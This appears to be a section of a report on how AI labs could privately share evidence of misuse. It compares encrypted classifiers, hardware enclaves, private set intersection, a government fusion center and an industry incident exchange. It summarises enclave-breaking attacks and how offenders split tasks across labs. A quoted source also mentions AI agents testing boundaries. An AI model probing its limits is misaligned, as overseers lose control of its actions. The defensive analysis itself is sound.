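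The labs might get labels from an encrypted head faster by computing the scores under encryption and then comparing them using secret sharing, since in HE-OFT the scores take seconds and the comparisons take minutes. Huang and colleagues mention hybrid systems that divide a neural network's work this way. With this split, a label might take a few seconds, but the labs holding the secret shares would have to be online for every query.

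### Running ordinary code in protected hardware

A hardware enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and signs an attestation, a report that identifies the software running inside. The labs could check the attestation, send their logs to the enclave, and use ordinary code there to train a classifier on the combined logs.

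In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) argue that this protection is now fast enough to use routinely. On Nvidia's B200 GPUs, it slowed language models by about 1% to 3% when they answered queries and by 10% to 13% during training on eight GPUs. Poor configuration could raise the slowdown for queries to between 30% and 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

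Training a small transformer for one pass over 100,000 messages would take 47 days on one GPU at FELID's encrypted rate, but probably only minutes in an enclave. The labs could also use a large backbone, compare accounts and look for mislabelled examples inside the enclave.

However, researchers keep breaking enclaves. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker inserts a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both work because current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. A fix would require changes to the processors, which *TEE Anchor* considers unrealistic to wait for.

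SecurityWeek reports that the keys TEE.fail extracts can also undermine the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, allowing an attacker to run AI workloads without an enclave. A lab could then receive a valid-looking attestation and send its logs to an unprotected machine.

These two attacks require physical access to the server, so none of the labs should host it. A guarded data centre that belongs to none of them would be safer, but guards would not stop attacks that use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which extracts a secret used to derive their attestation keys.

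*ORQ* (2025), a system for analysing private data, describes enclaves as having the lowest overhead and the greatest risks of the main approaches. An attacker who breaches an enclave can read whatever is inside. The labs could limit the damage by sending only their trained heads. The enclave could still merge them, test each one and discard any that looked harmful, without directly exposing any conversations.

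### Matching accounts across labs

Labs could use private set intersection to find out which payment details, email addresses or IP addresses their banned accounts have in common, without revealing the rest.

Exchanging hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from each entry, would not keep IP addresses private. The older and still common version of the internet protocol has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a rival could hash them all and match the results to the shared hashes.

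A classic solution scrambles each entry with two secret exponents, one held by each lab. Suppose a card number corresponds to 2. Lab A raises it to its secret power of 3 to get 8, and lab B raises the 8 to its own secret power of 5 to get 32,768. If lab B has the same card number on its list, it computes $2^5 = 32$, and lab A raises that to the power of 3, which also gives 32,768. The labs can match the results without seeing each other's entries. In practice they keep only the remainders after dividing by a very large prime, which makes it infeasible to work backwards.

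Private set intersection is fast. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026) compares several protocols for larger groups. With four parties holding 4,096 entries each, the protocols took between 0.01 and 3.76 seconds, depending on the protocol and network speed. The slowest protocol also protects against malicious parties.

Private set intersection protocols normally find only entries that are on every list, so they would miss an offender who used just two of the five labs. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) presents a protocol that finds entries held by at least a set number of parties. The protocol took 24.76 seconds with five parties, a minimum of three and 262,144 entries per party. The labs could also find offenders who use only two of them by running a two-party comparison for each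 of the ten pairs.

Matching has its own weaknesses. An offender can use a different card and email address at each lab, and thousands of innocent people may share one IP address. A dishonest lab could also add a rival's suspected customers to its list to learn which ones the rival has banned. Limiting the length of the lists would help, as would requiring each lab to commit to its list so that an auditor could check it later.

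Labs could go further and combine what matched accounts did. Meta's Private-ID protocol aligns two companies' records so that a later computation can use them without revealing them, and Gade and colleagues report that it can match over 100 million records in an hour. Labs could align their accounts, use secret sharing to combine the capability strings that Magnet produces for each session, and reveal only the accounts whose combined capabilities cover a known attack. This could catch someone who gets one harmless-looking part of a task from each lab, whom a shared classifier would miss. The method seems to need little computation, but nobody appears to have tried it.

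### Sharing rules, examples or classifiers openly

Sharing written rules or synthetic examples requires no cryptography. *Energy Consumption of TLS, Searchable Encryption and Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) discusses an approach in which the owner of private data generates artificial data from it and shares the artificial data instead. Training a logistic regression under encryption took about ten times as much energy as this approach on a similar dataset.

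It says this approach avoids privacy issues because the recipient never sees the original data. That claim seems too strong, since Lab E has only ten biology cases and a language model that imitated them closely could reproduce parts of real conversations. Someone at the lab would have to check the examples before releasing them. Rules have a different drawback, which is that an offender who obtained them would know what to avoid.

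Each lab could also train a head on its own logs and give it to the others. With linear heads, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores. If lab A's head gives a message a fraud score of 4 and lab C's gives it 1, a head with the average of their weights would give it 2.5. Labs that exchanged their heads openly could therefore build the same merged classifier as labs that encrypted the heads and decrypted the result.

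If the labs decrypt the merged head, encryption protects only the individual heads, and four colluding labs can get around even that protection. An advantage of open exchange over encryption is that the labs could test each head separately and leave out any that contained mistakes or deliberate damage. But every lab could see what its rivals' heads had learned without colluding, and a head trained on one lab's few cases would probably leak more about those cases than the merged head would.

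A lab could send a search instead of a classifier. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial in which an outside evaluator searched more than 200,000 private documents held by EleutherAI, a research group. The evaluator wrote the code using mock data in the same format. EleutherAI could review the code before running it, and inspected the results before releasing a summary. The search for the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it returned were relevant. For influenza, these figures were 57% and 21%.

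An investigator who uncovered a new kind of fraud could use the same method to ask other labs how many of their accounts fit the pattern. The other labs would see the search, and the investigator would have to trust that they had run it on complete logs.

### Giving the evidence to a trusted body

The labs could also report evidence to an institution they all trust. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), an article in the magazine *War on the Rocks*, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center for the United States. Hersman is a researcher at GovAI and previously directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

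Hersman argues that companies can see how people try to misuse their models and intelligence agencies know which groups are seeking weapons, but nobody combines this information. Existing channels lack the classified computers and security-cleared staff to do so. She points to June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the two sides had to improvise because they had no shared facts or established process.

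The center would receive patterns of suspicious behaviour and high-risk prompts and answers, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. It could still notice when two labs were describing the same group, and its analysis could help labs design classifiers. Hersman proposes barring the use of shared data to punish companies and limiting their legal liability. Combining anonymised data inside the center, rather than having companies exchange it, would also reduce antitrust risk. IAPS's *After Mythos* makes a related proposal for a federal hub under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

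A center like this could act on evidence too sensitive or too unusual for any automated system. But Hersman expects the group of people with security clearances to stay small and limited to US citizens, so many of the people who build classifiers would never see the evidence. Users might also object to their prompts going to a body that brings together the National Security Agency and the CIA, even without names attached.

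The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would be more open. More than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by Nvidia published the plan in August 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Organisations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI, and SAFE would publish lessons from them, including tests, detection rules and policies that software can apply automatically. No single company could control the findings.

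SAFE's backers argue that organisations now investigate most incidents internally, so others can't learn from them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because an AI agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. SAFE focuses on how AI systems fail, so it is poorly suited to cases where ordinary customers commit fraud or spread propaganda. Labs could still use its catalogue to distribute rules for detecting misuse.

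### Choosing a method for each task

In the table, "live use" means screening a message before the user sees the answer.

| Method | Who must be trusted | What others learn | Cost | Live use | Links an offender's accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold encryption, head stays encrypted | The server, and enough labs to prevent a colluding quorum | Labels for their own queries | 56 s per label with a GPU (projected) | Too slow | No |
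| Threshold encryption, head decrypted | Enough labs to prevent a colluding quorum | The merged head | Seconds per merge | Yes | No |
| Secure aggregation | At least one of the other labs | The merged head and total case counts | Under a second per merge | Yes | No |
| Secret sharing | At least one server, in the strictest versions | Only the agreed result | About 7 s per text with a whole backbone, in batches | Mostly too slow | Yes, if it also matches accounts |
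| Enclave | The chip makers and whoever can reach the machine | Only the agreed result, unless the enclave fails | 1–3% for queries, 10–13% for training | Yes | Yes |
| Private set intersection | Labs, to submit honest lists | Matching entries | 25 s for five lists of 262,144 entries | Only as a lookup of earlier matches | Yes, if the offender reuses details |
| Open rules, examples or heads | Recipients, to keep them confidential | Everything that is shared | Mainly staff time | Yes | No |
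| Fusion center | Its staff and the government | Selected cases, for cleared staff | Staff and secure facilities | No | Sometimes |
| SAFE | Its reviewers | Published lessons and rules | Mainly staff time | Through its rules | Unlikely |

Threshold homomorphic encryption is the best choice when the labs want to keep a merged classifier secret from one another for months and use it to review a few hundred flagged cases a day. One server can do nearly all the work, and the labs take part only briefly in each decryption. Secret sharing could produce labels faster, but its servers must exchange messages throughout every computation. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) similarly recommends homomorphic encryption for carefully redesigned queries and selected operations, and secret sharing where participants can tolerate the communication.

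If the labs intend to decrypt the head, secure aggregation works about as well, with simpler software and no shared key to protect. It is also enough for the count of missed cases described earlier.

Private set intersection works better for finding offenders who have accounts at several labs. For biological and chemical weapons, the labs should try written rules and synthetic examples before any joint training on logs. Of these methods, only an enclave is practical for training a large backbone on everyone's conversations, and the labs would have to accept that a hardware flaw could expose all those conversations.
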